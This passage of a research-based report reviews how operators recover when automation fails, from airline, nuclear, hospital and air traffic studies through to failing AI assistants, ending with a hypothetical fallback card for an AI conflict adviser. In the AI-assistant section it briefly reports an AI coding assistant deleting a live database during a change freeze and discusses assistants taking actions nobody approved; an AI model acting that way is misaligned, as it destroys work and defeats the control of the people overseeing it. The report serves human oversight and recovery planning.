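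*Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) examines a failure of automation more directly. The experiment, at the Dutch aerospace laboratory, tested 20 working Airbus A330 pilots in ten crews of two. The A330 normally manages its fuel with almost no help from the crew. The simulated flight was crossing the Atlantic with one of its two fuel computers already out of service, which the rules permitted. Then the automatic fuel management failed, which helped to hide a fuel leak.

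The aircraft leaked 1.5 kilograms of fuel per second, so every ten minutes of delay could mean losing another 900 kilograms. From a certain point in the scenario, crews had enough information to divert to another airport even if they had not diagnosed the leak. The researchers measured performance from that point and used each crew's stated plan to calculate how much fuel they would have had on landing.

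The best crew would have landed with about 4,470 kilograms of fuel, while the worst would have run out before landing, about 500 kilograms short. One crew's route was 6% longer than the shortest available diversion, and another's was 49% longer. All the pilots had the same qualification for the aircraft and access to the procedures, but this did not ensure similar recoveries.

Some crews had what Mohrmann and colleagues call "checklist bias". They assumed that the procedures would explain and solve the problem, and carried out steps that changed the state of the aircraft and made the failure harder to understand. Crews did better when they knew how the fuel system worked, understood the limits of the procedures, and read through a checklist before starting it. Crews that distrusted the procedures, or assumed that the computer was always at fault, also tended to perform poorly.

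This evidence for the expertise view is mixed. Checklist bias was more noticeable in pilots with less flying experience, but the researchers could not attribute the overall differences in how crews handled the automation to experience, rank or crew make-up. Pilots' knowledge of fuel systems may have mattered more than their hours flown.

The method also limits the conclusions. The researchers ranked the ten crews by performance and inferred that differences in behaviour between crews had caused the differences in ranking. With so few crews, a behaviour could coincide with a good result by chance. No crew worked without procedures, so the experiment can't show whether a poorly fitting checklist is worse than none.

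### How far a more general procedure can help

Supporters of written procedures can reply that these examples count only against narrow procedures. They propose choosing steps according to the symptoms and starting with a general step that makes the operation safe before anyone looks for the cause.

The nuclear study offers considerable support for symptom-based procedures, whose main purpose is to keep the reactor core safe. In each version of the emergencies, at least one crew, or about 10%, failed to identify the source of the problem and act on it correctly. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures would still eventually have led these crews to actions that prevented serious core damage.

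But the plant's condition would have become much worse first. In one emergency the plant would have lost a large amount of cooling water, and in another the water level in the reactor vessel would have fallen below 40%. Both conditions leave less margin for a further failure or mistake. A crew following a procedure can therefore prevent the worst outcome but still recover the plant more slowly than a crew who understood the problem.

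Procedure writers could close some of the gaps, for example by adding a link at the first plant to the procedure for the actual leak. The second plant already had a link, but most crews could not use it because the symptoms appeared too late. Roth and colleagues doubt that writers can anticipate every order in which symptoms might develop. They acknowledge that their results alone do not settle the question, and they also rely on real incidents and on experience in other fields.

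Symptoms with two possible causes are harder still. The crews deciding about safety injection saw the same low pressure whether they had a leak or had only cooled the system. A better procedure could tell them what else to check, but they would still have to judge whether cooling explained the whole drop.

Making the operation safe first works best when the same action is safe whatever the cause. In air traffic control, reducing traffic is usually such an action, and its main drawback is delay. In the Dutch experiment, a step telling crews to divert first and diagnose on the way could have saved some of them a lot of fuel. Captain Ed Pooley, whom Shorrock quotes in HindSight, argues similarly that when workload suddenly jumps, the aim should be to recover, or at least contain the problem, before it overwhelms people.

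Some failures have no single safe action. Starting safety injection would have helped the nuclear crews with their leak but might have delayed the return of water to the steam generators. On the 737 MAX, pilots could not hold the aircraft steady for long while MCAS kept pushing the nose down, so they had to stop it before they could do much else. The Lion Air crew might have benefited from a first step based on the symptom, such as cutting power to the tail motor whenever the nose kept dropping without their command, whether or not this looked like a runaway. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the aircraft's speed then prevented them from completing the recovery.

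General procedures work well when the cause of a failure is unknown, but less well when its effects combine unexpectedly or when an action helps one part of the system and harms another. In those cases, people need to know the system well enough to predict what a step will do. They also have to start the procedure, and the crew of Air France 447 never started the one for unreliable airspeed.

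## Noticing the failure and reaching the procedure in time

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed displays became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus's procedure for this began with memory items, in which pilots set a nose angle and an engine power that keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose much too far. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer gave enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

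The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, concluded in its final report (2012) that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, although they said aloud that the readings were gone. The two co-pilots in the cockpit when the readings failed had not practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

This crew did not need to find the cause, because the procedure was symptom-based and they had already named the symptom. Even a symptom-based procedure helps only if people notice the failure, realise which procedure applies, and still have the time and skill to carry it out. Most experiments test just one of these conditions.

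### Noticing that the automation has failed

People miss more failures when automation controls a task. *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* (Kim, 2019) cites research in which participants detected more than 70% of malfunctions when they controlled a task by hand, and markedly fewer when automation controlled it. Vigilance studies suggest that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Kim concludes that en-route controllers supervising a fully automated system would probably miss a failure unless a distinct alarm alerted them.

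Experienced operators have this problem too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a simulated aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment did no worse with an aid, but they had no other task.

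Whether people notice a failure also depends on how visible it is. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. A slow car, like a frozen radar picture, probably gives few signs that anything has changed.

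A written procedure helps only if staff have a reason to open it. They can use one for routine checks before anything seems wrong, such as confirming at the start of each shift that the conflict alert works. Without such checks, detecting a failure depends on the alarm, the display, and how closely people are following the task.

### Taking over from the automation

Once people know that the automation has failed, they have to resume work they may not have been doing. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested whether it matters which parts of the work people had kept doing. They divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation by assigning each part to the person, the computer or both.

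Thirty university students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The students could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, they had to take manual control three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the students what was happening.

Students generally did better in normal operation when the computer helped implement their choices. But those who had been working at levels of automation that let them queue boxes in advance took longer to regain control after a failure, and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley think these students had been concentrating on future boxes and neglecting the present ones. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) concluded more generally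 that people benefit most from automating implementation, but only while the automation works.

The results for awareness are harder to fit into this account. Students best understood which boxes mattered and how far they had progressed when the computer made or shared the choice of strategy, even under full automation. At one of these levels, automated decision making, they were also among the slowest to recover, so they could apparently understand the situation well and still be slow to take over. In an earlier experiment that Kaber and Endsley cite, by contrast, people with low awareness of an automated navigation task took longer to make decisions after the automation failed (Endsley and Kiris, 1995).

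Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to professionals. Wickens named the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder, because more automation improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation fails. The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 studies. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the degree of automation had no effect in that experiment, so it could not properly test whether gains in normal operation lead to worse performance after a failure.

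The dispute is partly about what kind of experiment to trust. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models have done little to predict how operators perform. *Impact of Automation*, a realistic study of railway signalling by Balfe and colleagues, also gives reason for caution. It found that more automation reduced perceived workload during disruption as well as in normal running, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But disruption to the trains is not a failure of the automation, so this result doesn't rule out a difficult takeover.

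The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the design view. Some ways of dividing the work make people slower to take over, at least in simple laboratory tasks, but the level of automation alone is not enough to predict a controller's delay. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls the findings on whether a medium degree of automation protects people from these problems "somewhat mixed".

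Designers could also try to keep supervisors mentally involved. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with eight staff and students who knew the simulator from earlier studies. The participants supervised a fully automated air traffic control system with about 12 aircraft in the sector at a time. Roughly every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and they had 30 seconds to answer. The easier questions mostly asked about the current traffic, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. The harder ones also asked for predictions, such as how soon a conflict would become critical.

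Participants supervised the automation for 7 or 29 minutes before it failed. An alarm then sounded, and they had to resolve four conflicts by hand. Their reported workload rose less sharply if they had been answering the harder questions, particularly after 29 minutes, but they did not control the traffic significantly better. Nobody let two aircraft get too close with either kind of question, and the number of instructions they gave did not differ significantly.

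Every participant answered questions of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether asking questions is better than asking none. The alarm also alerted participants to the failure, so they did not have to notice it themselves. Kim and colleagues point out that the questions kept participants informed about the traffic but gave them no practice in controlling it. They doubt that such a distracting tool should be used in a working control room, though it might be useful in training.

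### The first minute

A sudden failure can also startle people, and they may briefly think less clearly. Thackray and Touchstone (1983) studied this for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance*. Thirty students untrained in air traffic control monitored a simulated radar display for two hours. After an hour the aircraft stopped moving, and a burst of noise signalled that the radar had failed. The noise was quiet (67 decibels) for half the students and startlingly loud (104 decibels) for the others. The students then had to switch to a second task for five minutes, pressing the key that matched a number on a small display.

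Both groups took about the same time to make their first response, averaging 2.9 seconds with the loud noise and 2.8 with the quiet one. But the startled students varied much more. Some recovered almost at once, while others looked dazed. The startled group also made more errors in the first minute, an average of 3.1 compared with 1.9. After that, Thackray and Touchstone found no difference between the groups, either on the keys or when the students went back to the radar.

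These times are close to the fastest anyone could hope for, because the students knew that the radar would fail at some point, had practised the second task, and had nothing to diagnose. A controller who loses the radar without warning must also work out what has happened and what to do. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that a real emergency may have a second phase, after the initial shock, in which people judge whether they can cope. People may panic in this phase if they see no way out, and the experiment did not cover it.

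Earlier work on startle found a similar pattern. People regained control of simple movements within seconds, but did worse at mental subtraction for 30 seconds and at matching symbols for 17 to 31 seconds. Choosing between similar procedures is more like matching symbols than pressing a brake, so it would be sensible to keep the choices in the first minute very simple, or to have a colleague check that the team has the right page.

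Errors also seem to increase with stress over a whole emergency. Thackray and Touchstone cite data on 2,790 emergencies in multi-engine aircraft, in which about 16% of the crews' critical actions made the problem worse or failed to correct it. Other researchers asked experienced crew members to rate how stressful common emergencies were, and the error rate ranged from about 1% in the least stressful to 25% in the most stressful. The most stressful emergencies may also have been the hardest to handle, so stress may not explain the whole difference.

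When one failure leads to another, people may keep working on the first for too long. *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center. In it, 85 students monitored displays like those of an Airbus A320 while first the autopilot and then an engine failed. Students with better working memory corrected the first failure faster and switched more quickly to the next. Jipp suggests that automation could rank failures by priority and show the operator which one to deal with. A written procedure could similarly include points at which the reader stops to look for other failures, but she did not test this.

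### Emergencies that people expect

Startle is a reaction to a sudden, intense event such as a loud noise. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expected and what they find, and it can occur without any such event. Simulator training often lacks surprise because people know beforehand what will go wrong.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three events that airlines must include in regular training: a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every event both as it is presented in training and in a less predictable way. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came as they did in training, but their responses to unexpected events were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot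 to pilot.

The pilots had learned the same responses for both versions, so they knew the steps. They had practised responding, but had seldom needed to recognise the event and decide which response it called for. A memory item has the same weakness, because it saves the time needed to open a document only if the person realises it is time to use it.

Landman and colleagues reached a similar result with 20 airline pilots in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Pilots had more difficulty following the steps they had learned for recovering from a stall when the stall surprised them than when they anticipated it. In a later experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), the researchers trained two groups of ten pilots to control a faulty aircraft, one with varied and unpredictable faults and the other with predictable ones. The group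 trained with unpredictable faults did better when a new problem later surprised them.

In HindSight, Captain Pooley concludes that trainers must keep surprise scenarios secret. He wants "a huge library" of them, because pilots and controllers would soon learn a small set. Such a library would cost far more than repeating the same exercise every year, and the experiments don't show how large it would have to be.

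The same advice applies to testing a written procedure. An exercise that starts with the instructor announcing a radar failure tests whether controllers can follow the steps, but not whether they would reach for the document unprompted. To test that, the instructor has to simulate the failure without warning during an exercise that appears to be about something else.

### Having the procedure and keeping in practice

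Hospitals lose computer systems more often than control centres lose radar, so they provide some of the few records of how written procedures work in real failures. An electronic health record holds patients' histories, and staff use it to order tests and medicines. Hospitals prepare downtime procedures for when it is unavailable, such as using paper forms and telephoning urgent results.

Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of patient-safety events for *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018) and found 76 that explicitly described an event during an outage. In 35 (46%), either the downtime procedures did not exist or staff had not followed them. In 21 (28%), staff had followed the procedures successfully. About half of the 76 reports concerned laboratory orders and results, and common problems included identifying patients and passing on clinical information.

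The 46% does not measure how often procedures fail across all outages, because staff file reports when something goes wrong, and outages they handled smoothly are probably missing. The figure also combines hospitals that have no procedure, which need to write one, with hospitals whose staff ignore a good procedure, which need to find out why. Staff may not know about it, may be unable to find the forms, or may have found that it takes too long. Following the procedure did not always prevent trouble, since staff also filed reports in the 21 cases where they followed it.

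People who have the document also need the skill to follow its steps, and skill fades without use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

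This refines Bainbridge's warning about manual skill. Pilots who can still hold a steady course may need practice mainly in working out where they are and what is wrong. The equivalent skill for controllers would be keeping aircraft apart using only the flight strips, which some staff at the European centres had never learned to do. Reading a procedure aloud in a classroom would not restore that ability.

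Some of the best evidence on how often people need to practise comes from resuscitation. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions and rescue breaths every month, or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year.

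Controllers cannot simply adopt the monthly interval. Resuscitation is a physical skill done much the same way each time, and the researchers scored it against a demanding standard. Recovering from a system failure depends more on judgement, which may fade at a different rate. Still, the trial gives managers a reason to doubt that one exercise a year is enough, and two of the European centres rehearsed a loss of radar only that often. The NTSB's finding that American controllers lacked proficiency with a backup system adds to that doubt. A centre could test its own interval by giving controllers an unannounced exercise three, six or twelve months after their last one and comparing their performance.

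Repeating the same drill probably helps people carry out the steps faster and more reliably, while the pilot experiments suggest that varied, unannounced exercises help them recognise when to use those steps. An organisation with little simulator time might rehearse the steps briefly and often outside the simulator, and use its simulator sessions for unannounced exercises.

### A time budget

Planners can combine these conditions in a simple calculation. It breaks the "time needed" in the National Research Council panel's margin into parts:

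time left = time available − time to detect − time to find the page − time to carry out the steps

Finding the page includes deciding which page to look for. If the time left is positive, people can use the document. If it is negative only because of the search for the page, the urgent steps have to be memory items. If it would be negative even without the search, neither a document nor a memory item will work in time.

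All the numbers in this table are invented. They are in seconds, and the time available runs from the failure until the situation becomes dangerous.

| Situation | Available | Detect | Find the page | Carry out | Left, using the page | Left, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data lost, with a clear warning | 600 | 10 | 60 | 180 | 350 | 410 |
| Radar lost, with a clear warning and two aircraft converging | 90 | 5 | 40 | 60 | −15 | 25 |
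| The same, with a controller out of practice | 90 | 5 | 40 | 100 | −55 | −15 |
| The same as the second row, but the picture freezes without a warning | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | −60 | −20 |

When the centre loses its flight data, staff who work from the document have nearly six minutes to spare. Working from memory could save another minute that they do not need, and the operating-room trials suggest that they would miss more steps.

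When two aircraft are converging, searching for the page uses up the time the controller needs to separate them. The controller should know by heart the step that separates them, but not necessarily the whole procedure. If telling one aircraft to turn takes 20 seconds and keeps the pair apart for several minutes, the controller or a colleague can then open the document for everything else. The memory items for unreliable airspeed work similarly, keeping the aircraft flying while the crew looks up the remaining steps.

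The out-of-practice controller remembers what to do but takes too long to do it. More frequent rehearsal might bring the 100 seconds back to 60. In the last row, the controller is in good practice but notices the failure too late. A warning on the frozen display would help by cutting detection from 50 seconds to 5, but better wording or more training in the steps would not. If engineers cannot provide a warning, the centre can handle fewer aircraft at a time, so that a failure leaves more than 90 seconds before any two of them come too close.

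Planners would underestimate the risk of late responses if they filled in the table with average times. Thackray and Touchstone summarise simulator studies by the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, in which nuclear operators responded to realistic faults, each of which had a safe time limit for responding. Operators used 87% of the time allowed on average, but the average probability of missing the limit was 18%. For the worst fault, they took 2.6 times as long as the limit allowed.

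Operators in simpler laboratory tests had four seconds to respond to a warning light, and they failed to do so only about once in a thousand times. They knew from the light that they had to act, whereas operators in the simulator first had to decide that the fault was beyond their control and that the plant had to shut down. A procedure can shorten that decision if it states the reading at which operators must stop trying to fix the fault and shut the plant down.

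## Recovering from a failed AI assistant

People who rely on an AI assistant may have no indication of when to stop trusting it, because wrong advice can look exactly like right advice. No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have compared operators who had a written procedure for a failed AI assistant with operators who had none. Anyone who wants to know whether such a procedure helps must infer the answer from related studies, such as those on how often people accept wrong AI advice and how well they work without the AI.

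Two control-room studies come fairly close to testing recovery from a failed AI assistant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared several kinds of support for operators responding to alarms. In the hardest scenario, operators with prioritised alarms and paper procedures were more likely to succeed than those with digital procedures or AI support. In scenarios of low to moderate complexity, AI support helped operators make better decisions and respond faster. It also seemed to reduce their need to consult the procedures, which saves time while the AI works but probably leaves them less familiar with the document they would need if it failed. The study tested which support works best in a difficult situation, not how operators recover when the support itself fails.

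The other study, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Both groups of operators had on-screen procedures for every alarm, and one group also had an AI that suggested the root cause of a failure before the alarm sounded. Researchers could adapt this design to test directly whether a written procedure helps operators recover when the AI fails. They would switch off the AI partway through, or make it suggest the wrong cause, and give only half of the operators a procedure for that event.

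### Four ways an assistant can fail

An outage, in which the assistant stops working, is the easiest failure to write a procedure for because users can usually see it. The procedure could start when an error message appears or when the advice on the screen is older than a set limit. It could then tell staff how to do the task by hand and how much work to accept. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends documented manual fallback protocols for fertility clinics, because a cloud-based system could go down just as staff must decide when to transfer an embryo.

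Manual work is often much slower. In August 2023, a flight plan containing two waypoints with the same name shut down a flight planning system at NATS. *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025), a working paper from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that staff had to process flight plans by hand and airlines cancelled about 2,000 flights. That system was not an AI assistant, but organisations may come to depend on AI in the same way. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* gave the example of AI that reads a medical scan within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, instead of several weeks later. A hospital that has redesigned its appointments around this speed can't easily replace one AI system with another, so its procedure needs to specify which patients still get a scan that day if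 the AI fails.

An assistant can also become less accurate over time while appearing to work normally. This may happen because the people or equipment it deals with no longer resemble those in its training data. The fertility paper gives the example of a model trained on patients aged 28 to 38, which may score embryos less accurately for patients over 40. No single score would look odd, so the trigger for recovery has to come from records of many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of monitoring from checking outputs one at a time, and assigns it to different people, such as the system's developers. The recovery procedure would be for them or for a manager, and its steps could be to withdraw the assistant from the affected cases, inform its users, and test it again before bringing it back.

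As a hypothetical example, suppose controllers normally reject 5% of an adviser's suggestions, or about 50 of 1,000 each week. Their centre investigates if weekly rejections reach 71, which would almost never happen by chance at the normal rate. If the rejection rate rose to 8%, the count would reach 71 in most weeks. At 6%, it would do so in only about one week in twelve, so the centre might not notice the change for months. The count also depends on controllers recognising bad suggestions. If they trust the adviser too much, its advice could get worse while the rejection rate stays the same. To avoid this problem, the centre could ask a few controllers to solve a sample of past conflicts without seeing the advice, then compare their solutions with the adviser's.

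Confident wrong advice is often a silent failure, but some bad advice has visible symptoms. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to airport controllers. It lists three failures: the recommended order keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or the controller takes too long to understand it. A controller can notice all three without knowing the right order, so they would work as triggers for a symptom-based procedure. The procedure could tell the controller to disregard the advice, plan the landing order by hand, and recheck any recent advice already acted on. But if the advice is steady, clear and wrong, the controller can catch the error only by checking the advice against another source, such as the flight strips.

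Some assistants can act as well as advise, and may do things that nobody asked for. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding assistant had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. A recovery procedure for such cases could begin when a log shows an action that no person approved. According to *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a clinical team must be able to recognise that the AI's actions have become unsafe or unauthorised, interrupt them, reconstruct what happened, and redirect the patient's care. The time left for this depends on the patient's condition, how soon staff can step in, and whether they still have reliable information.

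Interrupting an AI assistant can cause harm. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawk, a prototype that controls simulated traffic. In one exercise, Hawk kept two aircraft apart by giving them complementary headings. If someone stopped such a system after it gave the first heading, the second aircraft would stay on its old course. So after "stop the assistant", the next step in a recovery procedure should be to look for unfinished actions, using a log that the assistant can't change.

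### How often people accept wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. Experience therefore helped radiologists resist wrong advice, as the expertise view predicts, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

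Training in how to use AI may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial shows that the errors lowered scores, but not that the doctors would have done better without the advice.

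*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, even among experts. A procedure that only tells people to be careful may therefore not help much. It could instead require a specific check, such as measuring the distance between two aircraft before accepting advice about them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would keep making such checks after hundreds of correct suggestions.

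Other results are less worrying. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and the cadets were no more willing than the public to take correct advice. Procedure writers need to consider both errors. If the trigger is too sensitive, people will keep switching off an assistant that works and will have more to do by hand.

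Evidence of automation bias also depends on the kind of study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without it. All four without it used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others recruited people online for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in the studies where experts did realistic tasks and still showed the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The rates above are therefore a poor guide to how often a working controller would accept bad advice about real aircraft.

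Agreement between a person and an AI system can also be misleading. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistake, the pathologist became more committed to it. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect. A written procedure should therefore not count the AI's agreement as a check. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a colleague who has seen neither answer.

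### Skill after routine use of AI

People who have noticed the failure still have to do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines how using AI affects doctors' ability to work without it. Doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland began using AI to point out possible growths, but they still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

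Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn the skill.

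The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the decline, because it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Even in the examinations done with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate before AI was introduced, which suggests that something else may have changed too. But if AI use did cause even part of the decline, it did so within a few months, among doctors who were still doing the whole examination by hand.

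The researchers also studied planned examinations without AI, not sudden failures. The doctors knew that the AI was off, so they had no failure to diagnose. They didn't need a procedure to tell them to look for adenomas, and it isn't obvious that a written step would have restored the missing 6 points. If the cause was lost attention or practice, the remedy is probably to keep practising, for example by doing a fixed share of examinations without AI. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, earlier research hasn't settled how much checking ability an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long that ability lasts, or how long people take to rebuild it. An organisation can't set a sensible practice schedule without at least a rough idea of how long the ability lasts.

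In its paper, IFATCA warns that air traffic controllers may also get worse at resolving conflicts by hand as AI takes over more of the work, and recommends simulator training and manual exercises. It argues that controllers need to be able to recognise failed or degraded equipment and need a way to disable it.

### What controllers say about procedures and workarounds

A recent survey suggests that controllers might follow a written fallback procedure even if it were inaccurate. *The impact of air traffic management automation* (Hendrikse, 2025), a doctoral thesis in aviation law at the University of Cape Town, combined a review of legislation with a qualitative survey of controllers. The controllers reported that automation failures significantly increased their workload. None could say how air traffic management currently uses AI, and most did not trust it. Hendrikse also found that controllers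 follow operational procedures "regardless of accuracy". In the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025), she says they reported following procedures "even when they aren't always accurate".

In allAfrica's *Air Traffic Control Is Becoming More Automated. Is Regulation Keeping Up?*, Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, reports on controllers from South Africa, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, North America, the UK and the rest of Europe. Most said that their automated systems did not work properly with one another, and that they worked around the limitations with temporary, non-standard methods. She reports that incidents followed, including aircraft coming closer together than they should. Some procedures had been written for older systems and did not match what the new ones could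 do.

Controllers reported both following inaccurate procedures and inventing workarounds. They may follow the rules for handling traffic, because their licence depends on it, but improvise with equipment that gets in the way. Or different controllers may have given the two answers. A qualitative survey can't show which explanation is right, or how common either habit is.

Either habit could cause trouble for the fallback procedure for an AI adviser. Suppliers may update the adviser several times a year. If nobody updates the procedure too, controllers who follow it faithfully may look for a warning that no longer appears. Controllers who rely on workarounds may have changed how they use the adviser so much that the written steps no longer describe their work. A centre could reduce both problems by retesting the fallback at each update with controllers who use the adviser every day.

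### A fallback for an AI conflict-resolution adviser

Carvell and colleagues, most of whom work for NATS or the Alan Turing Institute, report that no system in use anywhere automates controllers' decisions. Existing tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but do not suggest what to do. The adviser in this example is therefore hypothetical. It watches one en-route sector and suggests headings and levels that will keep aircraft apart. A controller accepts or rejects each suggestion, and a second controller handles coordination with other sectors. The pair can manage 18 aircraft with the adviser, but at most 12 without it.

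The card below is a sketch, and its thresholds are invented.

| Part of the fallback | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Trigger (any one is enough) | No new advice for 30 seconds when some is due; advice that would bring two aircraft within both 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other; advice on the same pair that changes three times in a minute; an instruction that no controller approved; an order from the supervisor |
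| Memory items | Stop accepting advice. Separate any aircraft that are already converging. Tell the supervisor, "Adviser off." |
| First actions from the card | The second controller switches off the adviser, reads the card aloud, and checks every suggestion accepted in the last ten minutes. The supervisor stops new traffic and finds a third person to look for conflicts. |
| Traffic limit | 12 aircraft. Nobody else enters until the sector is at or below this number. |
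| Return to service | Engineers explain the failure or rule out the dangerous causes. The adviser then runs out of the controllers' sight while a supervisor compares its advice with their decisions. Controllers start using it again in a quiet period, and the limit rises in steps. |

The triggers are mostly symptoms, and the memory items cover only the steps that can't wait for the card. The card also includes a check of past suggestions, which staff would not need after a radar failure. They need it here because an aircraft may still be flying a wrong heading that the adviser chose five minutes earlier, even after the adviser is switched off.

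Planners can calculate how long the sector will stay above its limit:

time to reach the limit = (aircraft now − limit) ÷ (exits per minute − entries per minute)

The sector has 18 aircraft and has to get down to 12, so 6 must leave. If one leaves every two minutes and none enter, this takes 12 minutes. If one still enters every four minutes, the sector loses only one aircraft in that time, and it takes 24 minutes. If one enters every two minutes, the number never falls. Neighbouring sectors may also need time to stop sending traffic, and each aircraft that enters before they do adds two minutes.

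The limit of 12 assumes that controllers have kept up their skill at working without the adviser. If months of using it have reduced the number of aircraft they can handle alone to 10, then 8 aircraft have to leave, which takes 16 minutes if none enter. Controllers following a card that still states 12 will start accepting traffic too soon.

Even 12 minutes is a long time when a conflict can develop in 90 seconds. Stopping new traffic is necessary, but it does little for the aircraft already in the sector. The adviser's design could help. According to Carvell and colleagues, NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that should keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. An adviser that followed the same rule would leave the traffic in a safer state when it stopped than one that relied on making a correction every minute, although the second might look more efficient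 on a normal day.

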